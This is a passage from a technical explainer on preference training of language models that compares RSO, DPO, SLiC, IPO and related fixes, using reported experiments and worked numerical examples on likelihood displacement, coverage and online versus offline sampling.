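Liu and colleagues sample 64 candidates per prompt and repeat the procedure until they have accepted eight. After each round they remove the accepted candidates and recompute the maximum reward. If the first round accepts only the candidate with reward 2.0, the one with 1.5 becomes the new maximum and is certain to be accepted in the second round, while the third candidate's chance rises to exp(−2), or 0.14. Each round therefore accepts at least one new candidate, and none appears twice. The eight accepted candidates form four pairs, which the ranker labels.

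The coefficient β controls how much weight the ranker's scores get. At β = 5 the three candidates have acceptance probabilities of 1, 0.90 and 0.74, and as β goes to infinity RSO accepts everything, which is the same as sampling from the SFT model. At β = 0.05 the second candidate's acceptance probability is about one in 22,000, and as β goes to zero RSO accepts only the highest-scoring candidate in each round. This is best-of-N selection, or selection of the top eight of 64 when eight are needed. Language-model developers usually mean something like this by "rejection sampling". In Lambert's description, they generate candidates, filter them with a reward model and fine-tune on the best, with no random acceptance step. Liu and colleagues tried β at 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 on the Reddit task, and 0.5 gave the highest win rate as scored by the ranker itself.

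In practice the surviving responses only approximate π\*. The reward is an estimate, there are only 64 candidates, and the sampling settings, the same as in SLiC-HF, already change the SFT model's distribution. Liu and colleagues also set the sampling coefficient to 0.5 and the loss coefficient, which they call γ, to 0.05, although the two are the same number in the theory. A reward advantage of 0.5 multiplies a response's probability relative to its rival's by 2.7 when the coefficient is 0.5, and by about 22,000 when it is 0.05. The pairs therefore came from a distribution that favours high-reward responses much less strongly than the one that minimises the loss. If RSO's advantage depended on sampling from exactly the right policy, this mismatch should have undermined it.

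### DPO as logistic regression, SLiC as a support vector machine

The same work relates the two main losses by treating each as a way to train a classifier that predicts which of two responses people prefer. The classifier's input is the difference between the two responses' shifts in log-probability, $s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)$ in the earlier notation, and its output before any conversion to a probability is $f = \gamma\,[s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)]$. DPO minimises $-\log\sigma(f)$, which is the loss of logistic regression. A support vector machine, another standard classifier, minimises the hinge loss $\max(0, 1 - f)$.

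SLiC is not exactly a support vector machine because it uses raw log-probabilities. Liu and colleagues remove that difference by measuring log-probabilities relative to the reference model. Their margin in log-probability is 1/γ, and they set γ to 0.05, which requires a gap of 20, whereas SLiC-HF used a margin of 1. Winata and colleagues note that GPO, a later framework, puts both losses in one general family.

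The distinction also helps test the estimation argument. Logistic regression estimates probabilities, so with enough data it can distinguish a 60% preference from a 95% one. The hinge loss for a single pair is lowest at f = 1 in both cases, because it is designed only to get the order right. It is not a likelihood and does not recover π\* even with unlimited data. If RSO works because it makes maximum-likelihood estimation correct, it should help the logistic loss more than the hinge losses.

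### Three losses and three sources

Liu and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter T5 with each of the three losses on pairs from each of the three sources. They used the Reddit summaries and a set of dialogues in which people had compared the helpfulness of responses from Anthropic's assistants. The outside judge was PaLM 2-L, a large Google model given a few worked examples. It compared each policy output with the text used for supervised fine-tuning eight times, four times in each order. The table shows how often it chose the policy's output.

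| Task and loss | Direct calibration | SFT samples, ranked | RSO samples, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, logistic (DPO) | 67.7% | 69.0% | 71.9% |
| Summaries, hinge on raw log-probabilities (SLiC) | 60.5% | 67.3% | 69.3% |
| Summaries, hinge relative to the reference model | 66.6% | 68.5% | 70.8% |
| Dialogues, logistic (DPO) | 24.0% | 39.6% | 41.0% |
| Dialogues, hinge on raw log-probabilities (SLiC) | 15.7% | 30.7% | 32.6% |
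| Dialogues, hinge relative to the reference model | 22.9% | 36.0% | 38.6% |

The sources rank in the same order in every row. On dialogues, nearly all the gain comes from replacing the human pairs with ranked samples of any kind, and RSO adds only one to three points. On summaries, RSO gains two to three points over SFT samples. That gain is about as large with the hinge losses as with the logistic loss, so it probably doesn't come from better maximum-likelihood estimation.

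A simpler explanation is that RSO selects better candidates from a larger pool. It picks eight out of 64 samples, while the plain sample-and-rank runs in the table drew only eight. The earlier plain run with all 64 summaries and a full tournament came within a point of RSO. Pairing the 64 at random and training on those 32 pairs gave only 68.8%. A full tournament favours strong candidates, as RSO does, and that seems to account for most of the gain. Small differences deserve little weight, because what appears to be the same SFT-sample policy scores 69.0% in the paper's main results and 68.5% in its separate comparison of sampling schemes.

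With an 11-billion-parameter policy and the logistic loss, direct calibration scored 85.0% on summaries, SFT samples 85.7% and RSO 86.0%. On dialogues the scores were 52.8%, 66.8% and 70.3%. The larger policy nearly closed the gap between the methods on summaries but not on dialogues. Because the policy was now as large as the ranker on dialogues, having a ranker larger than the policy cannot be the whole reason that sampling helped there.

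RSO also helped when the task changed. Liu and colleagues applied the Reddit model to a set of news articles, assumed that no human summaries or judgements existed for them, and used the Reddit-trained ranker to label summaries of the articles. With the logistic loss, direct calibration on the Reddit pairs won 37.4% of comparisons, training on SFT samples won 38.6%, and RSO won 39.7%. Sampling allows this transfer because it needs only new prompts, whereas direct calibration can use only prompts whose responses people have already judged.

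### The human ratings

Liu and colleagues also asked crowd workers to rate the three policies' responses from 1 to 5 and choose the best. Three people judged each item. The table gives the share of items on which a majority chose each policy, with its average rating in brackets. The shares do not add up to 100% because some items had no winner.

| Task and loss | Direct calibration | SFT samples, ranked | RSO samples, ranked |
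|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, logistic | 21% (3.84) | 10% (3.74) | 48% (4.02) |
| Summaries, hinge relative to the reference model | 21% (3.80) | 11% (3.68) | 46% (3.97) |
| Dialogues, logistic | 15% (3.04) | 22% (3.21) | 31% (3.37) |
| Dialogues, hinge relative to the reference model | 13% (3.33) | 22% (3.56) | 33% (3.60) |

People and PaLM 2 both rated RSO best on both tasks, and both rated sampling from the SFT model above direct calibration on dialogues. On summaries, PaLM 2 gave the same order, but people chose direct calibration about twice as often as sampling from the SFT model.

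Part of this reversal may come from offering three choices. The two sampled policies learned from the same ranker and the same model's text, so their summaries may have been similar. If RSO's were usually slightly better, they would have taken votes that plain sample-and-rank might have won in a head-to-head comparison with direct calibration. However, vote splitting does not affect the average ratings, which also favour direct calibration, by about a tenth of a point.

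The test was probably small. The 47 raters did a median of 16 tasks each, which suggests about 250 items over the four comparisons, or about 60 per comparison. At that size, the difference between 21% and 10% would be about seven summaries. The same pattern appeared with both losses, so it may be real, but it doesn't support a firm ranking of direct calibration and plain sample-and-rank on this task. It is still evidence against the claim that moving from human pairs to SFT samples is always an improvement.

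### Prompts, pair counts and checkpoints

On summaries, the three sources differed in their prompts as well as their responses. The sampled pairs used the roughly 117,000 posts from supervised fine-tuning, while direct calibration used the posts that people had judged. On dialogues, the prompts were probably the same, because the preferred responses in the human data also served as the fine-tuning targets. The gap is much larger on dialogues, so different prompts cannot be its main cause.

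Sampling also produced more pairs, about 470,000 (four per Reddit post) compared with about 93,000 human comparisons. The experiment with 64 candidates suggests that quantity mattered little, because eight times as many randomly matched pairs raised the judge's score by only 0.3 points. *RS-DPO* (2024) gives similar evidence for a related method, which samples responses and selects pairs by the size of the reward gap. The method kept its advantage over the alternatives on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, even with its training set cut to one pair per original prompt (10,300 on one dataset and 12,193 on the other).

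The ranker chose the checkpoint for every policy, including those that had not trained on its labels. Its scores exaggerated the benefit of sampling. On dialogues with the logistic loss, SFT samples were 33 points ahead of direct calibration according to the ranker, but 16 points ahead according to PaLM 2. This bias may also have led the ranker to pick a poor checkpoint for direct calibration. Choosing by human ratings might have narrowed the 16-point gap, but is unlikely to have closed it.

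### Later tests of RSO

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, found a much smaller advantage for RSO on prompts from the same helpfulness data. They generated the fixed pairs with a 3-billion-parameter model and trained a policy from the same base model, so the pairs resembled the policy's own output. A 13-billion-parameter reward model, used in place of human judges, gave the SFT model a score of 0.27, DPO on the fixed pairs 2.15 and RSO 2.25. GPT-4 preferred RSO's response on 36 of 100 prompts and DPO's on 30, with 34 ties.

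Xiong and colleagues blame RSO's modest result on the rejection step. If the best response scores 1 point more than a typical one and β is 0.1, as in their experiments, RSO accepts about one candidate in 22,000. At Liu and colleagues' β of 0.5, it would accept about one in seven. When the number of candidates is fixed, such a low acceptance rate can leave a sample that approximates the target poorly. Xiong and colleagues therefore approach the target in stages, lowering β a little each time and sampling from the previous stage's distribution. In this example, eleven stages would each accept about 40% of candidates. The staged version scored 2.59, and its responses were on average no longer than DPO's, so length does not explain the improvement.

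A test with a stronger model found almost no benefit from RSO. In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an openly released chat model from Meta, with DPO on the best and worst of five of its own responses to each prompt. Adding a version of RSO that used each response's rank instead of its raw reward improved the average of four win rates by 0.09 points. When the loss also corrected for response length, adding RSO lowered the average by 0.93 points. The baseline already used the model's own samples and selected a strong response for each pair, so RSO had less room to improve it.

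### Why summaries and dialogues may differ

The choice between human pairs and the model's own samples mattered far more for dialogues than for summaries, perhaps partly because of what the human data contained. The Reddit comparisons included some summaries better than the SFT model's own. On dialogues, supervised fine-tuning had already trained the model to imitate the preferred responses, so the model had less to learn from the human pairs. Consistent with this, direct calibration on dialogues did no better than fine-tuning on the best-ranked of the model's own samples (24.0% against 25.0%, as judged by PaLM 2), but on summaries it did much better (67.7% against 53.8%).

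Dialogue responses are also longer and more varied than one-paragraph summaries, which gives a small model more ways to make mistakes. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks about posting a letter. The direct-calibration policy repeatedly tells the user to ask for a tracking number, while the RSO policy recommends first-class mail. One hand-picked example is weak evidence, but a 24% win rate suggests that poor answers were common.

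Xiong and colleagues used the same kind of dialogue, and direct training on fixed pairs came close to RSO when a model similar to the one being trained had written the responses. The comparison isn't clean, because a reward model also replaced the human labellers and probably gave more consistent labels. Still, the result suggests that direct calibration did badly on Anthropic's data because a small T5 was learning from text unlike its own, not because dialogue is unsuited to fixed pairs.

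## What goes wrong when a model is trained on responses it would not write?

Preference training on text unlike the model's own can go wrong in several ways. It can make the chosen responses less likely, or push the policy towards responses the data don't cover. It can also give too much weight to common comparisons, or slow down on a pair before the policy ranks the two responses correctly. Researchers have proposed a different fix for each problem. Some of these problems, including one of the worst recorded cases, also occur when a model trains on its own samples.

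### A pair fixes only a ratio

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. People preferred A to B, and nobody judged C. The SFT model, which is also the reference model, gives A and B a probability of 5% each and C the remaining 90%. The table shows two states that training could reach.

| | A (chosen) | B (rejected) | C (unjudged) | Ratio of A to B | DPO loss at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
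| Start | 5% | 5% | 90% | 1 | 0.69 |
| One possible result | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% | 5 | 0.18 |
| Another | 25% | 5% | 70% | 5 | 0.18 |

The loss is the same for both results because it depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's. SLiC's hinge term also falls from 1 to 0 in both cases. But in one of them, the response people preferred has become five times less likely, and C now has nearly all the probability.

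The likelihood of chosen responses can fall even when training succeeds. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is benign if the responses that become more likely are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the same fall on held-out pairs.

The loss permits the bad result, but that doesn't explain why training would reach it. If a model could adjust each response's score separately, a DPO step would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's alone, and A would become more likely. The cause must be that responses share the language model's parameters, so changing one response's score also changes others.

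Razin and colleagues trained three small open models with DPO on a single prompt that asked for agreement or disagreement in one word. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". With one prompt and one-word answers, limited model capacity and interference between many training examples are unlikely to explain these drops, although earlier explanations had blamed them.

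Their explanation is geometric. A language model stores a vector for each token and scores the token by multiplying its vector by one that represents the context. A DPO step moves the context vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. If the two tokens are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remainder may point towards something unrelated. Suppose the vectors are (2, 0) for "No", (2, 1) for "Never" and (−2, −1) for "Yes", and the model is trained to choose "No" over "Never". The difference between those two vectors is (0, −1). Moving the context vector two units in that direction leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 2 and raises that of "Yes" by 2. If the three words had probabilities of 85%, 5% and 10% before the step, they have 53%, 0.4% and 46% after it. "No" has become far more likely relative to "Never", but the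 model now says "Yes" almost half the time.

### Pushing down what is already unlikely

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes another cause of the same result, one that depends more directly on who wrote the responses. When training pushes down one output of a model, the scores of all the others rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely output gains most. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

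In the three-response example, a downward push of size 2 on B alone raises A's score by 0.1 and C's by 1.8, and lowers B's by 1.9. The probabilities become 1.0% for A, 0.1% for B and 98.9% for C, almost exactly the bad result in the table. If B had started at 50%, with A at 5% and C at 45%, the same push would lower A only to 4.1%. The damage is greatest when the rejected response was already improbable, as a response from another model often is.

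With one-word responses, the upward push on A would cancel this effect. But longer responses soon diverge, and training then pushes down the rejected text's tokens in contexts where the chosen text provides no upward push. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the two pressures interact in complicated ways in real models.

They also trained models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from existing datasets, and tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of response to 500 of the prompts, including paraphrases of the chosen and rejected texts. During DPO the gap between chosen and rejected responses widened, but none of the tracked responses became more likely. The probability went instead to whatever the model already favoured. They built a text from the model's most probable token at each position of the chosen response, and its log-probability rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs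 (passes through the data). This concentration makes repeated phrases more likely.

Their counterintuitive fix was to fine-tune the model on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones before DPO, so that the rejected ones were no longer improbable when DPO began to push them down. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse, winning 47% of comparisons against a model trained the usual way, with ChatGPT as the judge. After four epochs of DPO it won 69%, or 60% with Claude as the judge. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes this as making the rejected responses more on-policy, and explains the advantage of DPO on a model's own samples in the same way. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead addresses the downward pushes with an optimiser that avoids the steeply curved directions along which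 they grow fastest.

Dropping the rejected responses would remove the problem, but including them produced most of the improvement in SLiC-HF. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) also finds signs that learning from rejected responses helps DPO generalise better than supervised fine-tuning.

### Displacement on the model's own samples

Training a model on its own responses can also backfire. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models, which already refused most unsafe requests, refuse more of them. They sampled two responses from each model for every prompt and marked refusals as preferred. If both responses were refusals, or neither was, a reward model picked the winner. DPO on these on-policy pairs cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%.

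For over 70% of the prompts, both samples were refusals, so the models were learning to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never". Razin and colleagues also trained on human-labelled responses to the same benchmark from a range of other models. The chosen responses then became more likely, and the refusal rate did not drop. In this case the other models' pairs were safer to train on, apparently because the two responses in each pair differed more.

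To find harmful pairs in advance, they computed a similarity score from the model's internal vectors. The score sums the vectors along each response, takes the dot product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the chosen response's sum. On subsets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, the chosen responses' likelihood fell more as the score increased, and it rose on the lowest-scoring subsets. The number of words that differed between the two responses was not a useful predictor. Refusal rates went up when they trained on only the 5% of their refusal data that scored lowest on a length-corrected version of the score.

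The more common repair adds a likelihood term, $-\lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, like the fine-tuning term in SLiC-HF. With λ at 0.1, this adds 0.46 to the loss of the bad result in the table but only 0.14 to that of the good one, so their losses are no longer equal. In the refusal experiment, the term prevented the drop, but filtering the data raised refusal rates more. The term also trains the model to imitate every chosen response, including those chosen only because the alternative was worse. It does not prevent every kind of drift, since direct calibration in SLiC-HF included such a term and its summaries still kept getting longer.

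A response's likelihood sometimes should fall. If A and B are both mediocre and C is excellent, a good policy should move probability from both of them to C. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which DPO does this correctly, because the features that distinguish A from B also identify the better response missing from the data. Without such shared features, DPO can raise the probability of a poor response by mistake. Kim and colleagues point out that a small gradient step raises a response's probability only if the response wins its comparisons more often than the current policy implies. A response that wins 60% of the time when the policy implies 80% should become less likely, even though it is usually chosen.

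### What the data do not cover

Nothing in the three-response example told the model whether C was good. Coverage measures how serious such gaps are. If μ is the distribution that the responses in the data came from, it covers a policy π with coefficient $C$ when

$$\max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} \le C$$

Suppose the data source writes A 60% of the time, B 39% and C 1%. A policy that writes A 90% of the time and B 10% has a coefficient of 1.5. A policy that always writes C has a coefficient of 100, because C makes up only 1% of the data.

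Song and colleagues analyse the case where μ is the reference model. They prove that DPO comes close to the best policy if this coefficient is bounded for every policy the model could become, a condition they call global coverage. The guarantee weakens in proportion to $C$. Without global coverage, they prove, DPO has no guarantee, even if it has learned the rewards of the responses in the data almost perfectly.

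Their proof is another three-response example. The reference model produces only the first two responses, and DPO recovers both rewards with the same small error. If the rewards are equal, the best policy gives each of the two responses a probability of 50%. With an error of 0.1 at β = 1, each gets 45.2% instead, and the missing 9.5% goes to the third response. The reference model gives that response zero probability, so the KL divergence from the reference model is infinite. This doesn't affect the DPO loss, because the error cancels when the first two responses are compared. A real language model never assigns exactly zero probability, so the divergence would be large but finite. Gopalan and colleagues also question whether DPO training would arrive at such a policy.

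PPO is better protected because it estimates the KL penalty on samples from the current policy. If the policy starts producing the third response, that response appears in the samples and incurs the penalty. Song and colleagues show that, if the reward model's scores are bounded, PPO-style training needs coverage only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

This suggests a repair that uses the model's own samples but no ranker. Song and colleagues' hybrid method trains with DPO on the fixed pairs while sampling unlabelled responses from the current policy to estimate and penalise its KL divergence. On the Reddit summaries, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, this raised the win rate measured by GPT-4 from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the divergence from 69 to 49, though the hybrid still fell short of published results for PPO. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback,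 plain DPO lowered its MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while the hybrid kept it at 8.09. Some of the harm in direct calibration therefore comes from not checking what the policy has started to write, and this checking doesn't require new judgements.

Global coverage is a severe requirement because the data must cover even policies nobody would want. A weaker condition requires the data to cover only the one good policy we hope to match. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) measures this coverage for each prompt by the sum of $\pi^*(y \mid x)^2/\mu(y \mid x)$ over responses. If π\* is the policy that gives A 90% of the time and B 10%, the sum is about 1.4. For the worst policy, which always gives C, it is 100. Earlier variants of DPO had guarantees that depended only on the sum for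 π\*, but they assumed some knowledge of μ. For UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many models including GPT-4, nobody outside the companies concerned can compute μ.

Barla and colleagues avoid the assumption by splitting the preference data into parts and training a separate policy on each. When generating text, they favour responses that all the policies give a reasonable probability. A response that only one policy rates highly, perhaps because of a quirk in its share of the data, is therefore given little probability. Their proof covers models that can set every response's probability independently, and the bound grows with the square of the number of possible responses, so it guarantees little for real text. Their experiments are more persuasive. On UltraFeedback, plain DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few epochs and then dropped sharply, and the checkpoint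 with the lowest validation loss was not the best one. The ensemble's win rate rose and then held steady.

The same experiments also tested the likelihood term. At its best epoch for each model, DPO with the term won 69.7% of comparisons against the starting model for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and 72.4% for Mistral-7B. The ensemble won 76.1% and 87.2%, respectively, but unlike the likelihood term, it needs several models at generation time.

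### How often each comparison occurs

Good coverage does not help if the model cannot represent the true reward. In Gopalan and colleagues' one-parameter example, the reference model gave each of the three responses a probability of 33%, so the coverage coefficient could not exceed 3. DPO still made the best response less likely when most pairs compared the other two. Song and colleagues' guarantee does not apply because it assumes that DPO learns the rewards accurately on the data, which this policy cannot do.

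This failure is worse than likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response still gains on the rejected one, because the second-best response moves ahead of the best. In a fixed human dataset, the number of comparisons of each kind depends on what the collectors chose to compare. Pairs sampled from the model in the example would have the equal mix that moves DPO in the right direction. This supports sample-and-rank, but one small example can't show that a model's own frequencies are generally the right ones.

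Gopalan and colleagues' fix, AuxDPO, adds an extra adjustable number for each response in the data to the reward that the policy implies. These numbers absorb the part of the true reward that the policy can't express, and a constraint stops them from absorbing anything the policy could have learned. In the example, the true rewards are 2, 3 and 1, and the constraint requires the first two responses to have equal extra numbers. The rewards then split into (−0.5, 0.5, 0) for the policy to learn and (2.5, 2.5, 1) for the extra numbers. At β = 2, the probability of the best response rises to about 42%, whatever the mix of comparisons.

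Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.4% on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, before preference training. Training on UltraFeedback raised its accuracy to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. A variant of DPO that penalises falls in the chosen response's likelihood reached 32.6%, so protecting that likelihood helped here too, though less than AuxDPO did.

Weighting the pairs can also change their effective frequencies. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, imagine sampling pairs of responses from the current policy and keeping only those already labelled in the human dataset. Each pair would appear in proportion to the product of its two responses' probabilities under that policy. Weighting the DPO loss by that product should therefore imitate on-policy training without generating any responses.

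In practice the products are too small and variable to use as weights, so Zhou and colleagues use the average probability per token (a geometric mean). If the tokens of two responses average 0.6 and 0.5, the pair has a weight of 0.30. A less familiar pair averaging 0.3 and 0.2 has a weight of 0.06, a fifth as much. For responses of 100 tokens, the true products would differ by a factor of about 10⁷⁰. The method therefore still gives the second pair some influence, although real on-policy sampling would never produce it. A further adjustment divides by the model's confidence at each position, so that text the model would typically write gets a weight near 1 even on prompts where it has low confidence.

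*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) objects that a proper correction must also divide by the original source's probability of writing each response. Suppose the policy would write each of two responses 20% of the time. If the source wrote one 40% of the time and the other 5%, their weights should be 0.5 and 4, but *WPO* gives them equal weight. Equal weights are right only if the source was equally likely to write either response. When the source's probabilities are unknown, as they usually are, assuming they are equal may be the best available option.

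Zhou and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback pairs from other models, averaging over five random seeds. Their main measure was AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a GPT-4 judge prefers a model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers. Weighting raised DPO's win rate from 20.6% to 24.4% for a Mistral model and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but MT-Bench scores barely changed. Adding outputs from the model itself had a much larger effect, with unweighted DPO reaching 37.9% on the Mistral model, although the data in that comparison also differed in ways other than who wrote it. Weighting can only change how much each already collected response counts. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) also points out that the weighted loss still rewards only the relative margin between the two responses, so it can fall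 while both become less likely.

### When the reference model has the order wrong

DPO judges progress relative to the reference model. Write $\Delta_\theta$ for the chosen response's log-probability minus the rejected one's under the policy, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ for the same difference under the reference model. The strength of each pair's gradient is proportional to

$$w = \sigma\big(-\beta\,(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

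which is 0.5 at the start of training and shrinks as the policy improves on the reference. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, argue that it can shrink too soon. Suppose $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is −3, so the reference model finds the rejected response about 20 times as likely. With β at 1, once training has brought $\Delta_\theta$ up to −1, the weight is only 0.12. The policy still finds the rejected response 2.7 times as likely as the chosen one, but the pair has lost most of its influence. Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction. With β at 0.1, a more typical value, margins of −30 and −10 have the same effect, and differences of that size are common between whole responses.

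Such pairs are also common. Yuan and colleagues computed the margin for the UltraFeedback training pairs under three versions of Llama-3-8B. Even under the best version, which had already had preference training, about 45% of pairs had a negative margin, so a better reference model only partly solves the problem. Sampling responses from the model would not remove such pairs either. Unless the ranker tends to favour likelier responses, the chosen response will be less likely under the model than the rejected one in about half of the model's own pairs, though the margins should usually be smaller in size than with outside text.

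Whether the satisfaction is premature depends on the goal. Because of the KL penalty, the optimal policy may rightly leave a better response less likely than a worse one, as in the two-response example at β = 1. The margin may also be negative only because the chosen response is longer. Still, what users see depends on the policy's actual probabilities.

The proposed repair replaces $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ with zero whenever it is negative and otherwise leaves DPO unchanged. In the example with β at 1, the weight rises from 0.12 to 0.73. With everything else equal, the policy ordered 60.4% of held-out pairs correctly, up from 55.9%, and the new model won 55.9% of comparisons with the DPO model. The larger gains in Yuan and colleagues' main results, such as a rise from 24.3% to 34.7% on AlpacaEval 2, also involve a better reference model and an added margin. Across four win rates, the full method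 beat DPO by an average of 8.9 points, compared with 4.7 points without these two additions.

The method assumes that the labels are right. If a label is wrong and the reference model's ranking is right, the method pushes the policy harder towards the mistake. Human labellers disagree often enough that this must happen fairly regularly.

### Does the gradient vanish for very unlikely responses?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) go further in *P²-DPO*, arguing that DPO cannot learn from a chosen response to which the reference model gives almost no probability. This is part of their case for using self-generated pairs to train models that answer questions about images. DPO's implied reward for the chosen response is $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. As $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ approaches zero, they argue, the reward goes to infinity, so the weight $w$ goes to zero and the gradient vanishes.

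The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so the two assign every response the same probability, whereas the argument holds the policy's probability fixed while the reference model's shrinks. The logarithm of their ratio therefore starts at zero, whether the response has a log-probability of −30 or −300, and every pair has a weight of 0.5 at the first step. The rest of the gradient isn't small either. After the point where the two responses first differ, the upward push on each token of the chosen one is proportional to one minus that token's probability, so unlikely tokens get the strongest push. Zhang and colleagues are right that the optimal policy can't produce a response whose reference probability is exactly zero, but language models don't assign exact zeros. Their method may work well for other reasons.

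Saturation can occur later in training. With β at 0.1, the weight falls to 0.01 once the policy's margin exceeds the reference model's by 46. A chosen response could rise from −300 to −254 and lose nearly all its influence, although the model would still never write it. The weight falls just as far if the chosen response stays at −300 and the rejected one drops from −40 to −86.

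## Is the gap due to coverage, quality or who did the sampling?

When a model trains on its own samples, the data cover different responses, those responses improve along with the policy, and the policy learns mostly from text it was already likely to write. SLiC-HF and RSO compared whole procedures, so their results cannot separate the effects of these changes. Two studies from 2024 tried to do so, using models that are small by current standards (770 million to 11 billion parameters).

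### The same labels by two routes

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, gave online and offline training the same preference data and loss. To measure quality without hiring people, they trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 on human comparisons and treated its judgements as the truth. They used this "golden" model to relabel every pair in the human data and later to evaluate the finished policies.

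Offline training used the relabelled pairs directly. Online training used them only to train a ranker, which labelled new pairs sampled from the current policy at every step. The ranker and the policy each had 770 million parameters, so online training did not benefit from a larger ranker. Sample-and-rank may have had that benefit in SLiC-HF, where the ranker was fourteen times the size of the policy.

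Both routes used the IPO loss (Identity Preference Optimization). In the earlier notation, where $s_\theta(y)$ is the shift in a response's log-probability from the reference model, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big]$$

With β at 0.1, IPO's target for the gap between the two shifts is 5. A gap of 3 and a gap of 7 both give a loss of 4, so IPO penalises overshooting, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens. If judges prefer one response 75% of the time, the expected IPO loss is lowest at a gap of 2.5, while DPO's is lowest at 11. If they always prefer it, IPO's best gap is 5 and DPO's is infinite. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that IPO was designed to prevent this unlimited widening, because a model trained with DPO can end up always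 giving the same response.

A policy's quality also depends on how far training has moved it from the SFT model. As the KL divergence between the two grows, quality as judged by the golden model first rises and then falls, because the policy begins to exploit errors in the ranker or quirks of the fixed pairs. Since comparing one online checkpoint with one offline checkpoint could therefore be misleading, Tang and colleagues plotted the win rate of many checkpoints against their KL divergence. They measured win rate against a policy trained online with the golden model as the ranker.

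They used four datasets: the Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and side-by-side votes from Chat Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Online training reached a higher peak on all four and usually did better at the same KL divergence. The difference was largest for summaries and helpfulness. Tuning doesn't explain the difference, since they tried several learning rates, values of β and training lengths offline but only one configuration online. However, ranking was probably easier than usual, because the golden model, the ranker and the policies were all T5s and the golden labels had none of the disagreement found among human labellers.

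The comparison also differs from SLiC-HF's. Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned the SFT model on both the chosen and rejected responses in every pair, so the fixed pairs already resembled its own output. In this respect, their offline runs were closer to one round of sample-and-rank than to direct calibration on unfamiliar text. Online training drew 32 new pairs from the current policy at each of 4,000 steps, or about 128,000 in total. The gap therefore mainly measures the benefit of renewing the samples during training, which SLiC-HF's sample-and-rank did not do.

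### Replaying the online data

If online training does better only because its data cover more good responses, an offline policy should catch up when it trains on those responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every batch from the online runs. Training a new policy on the batches in their original order reproduced the online run, as it should, since the starting model, data and updates were the same. They then shuffled the batches, which changed the order but kept every prompt, response and label.

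Training on the shuffled data did little better than training on the ordinary fixed pairs, except on Chat Arena, where it came close to online training. Elsewhere, coverage alone could not explain the gap, because the shuffled and online runs had exactly the same coverage.

A small amount of shuffling did no visible harm, but performance dropped as the shuffling increased. The samples therefore don't have to come from the current policy, as long as they come from a recent one.

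This result is hard to explain only by how informative the data are. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified setting that each on-policy update improves the coverage of the next batch, so later data become more informative. This explains why online data are better than samples from the initial policy, but not why the same online data lose most of their value when their order changes.

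There are at least two possible reasons why order matters. Early in a shuffled run, the policy trains on responses that only a much more advanced policy would generate. Late in the run, it trains on weak responses from the beginning of online training, which could undo some of its progress.

### Pairs from a stronger policy

Tang and colleagues tested whether weak responses were the problem by generating both responses in each pair with the final online policy, which had a high win rate. The golden model then labeled the pairs. Training on them for 20,000 steps barely improved the SFT model. As in the earlier examples, training may have widened the gap in probability between the two responses while leaving both too unlikely for the policy to write.

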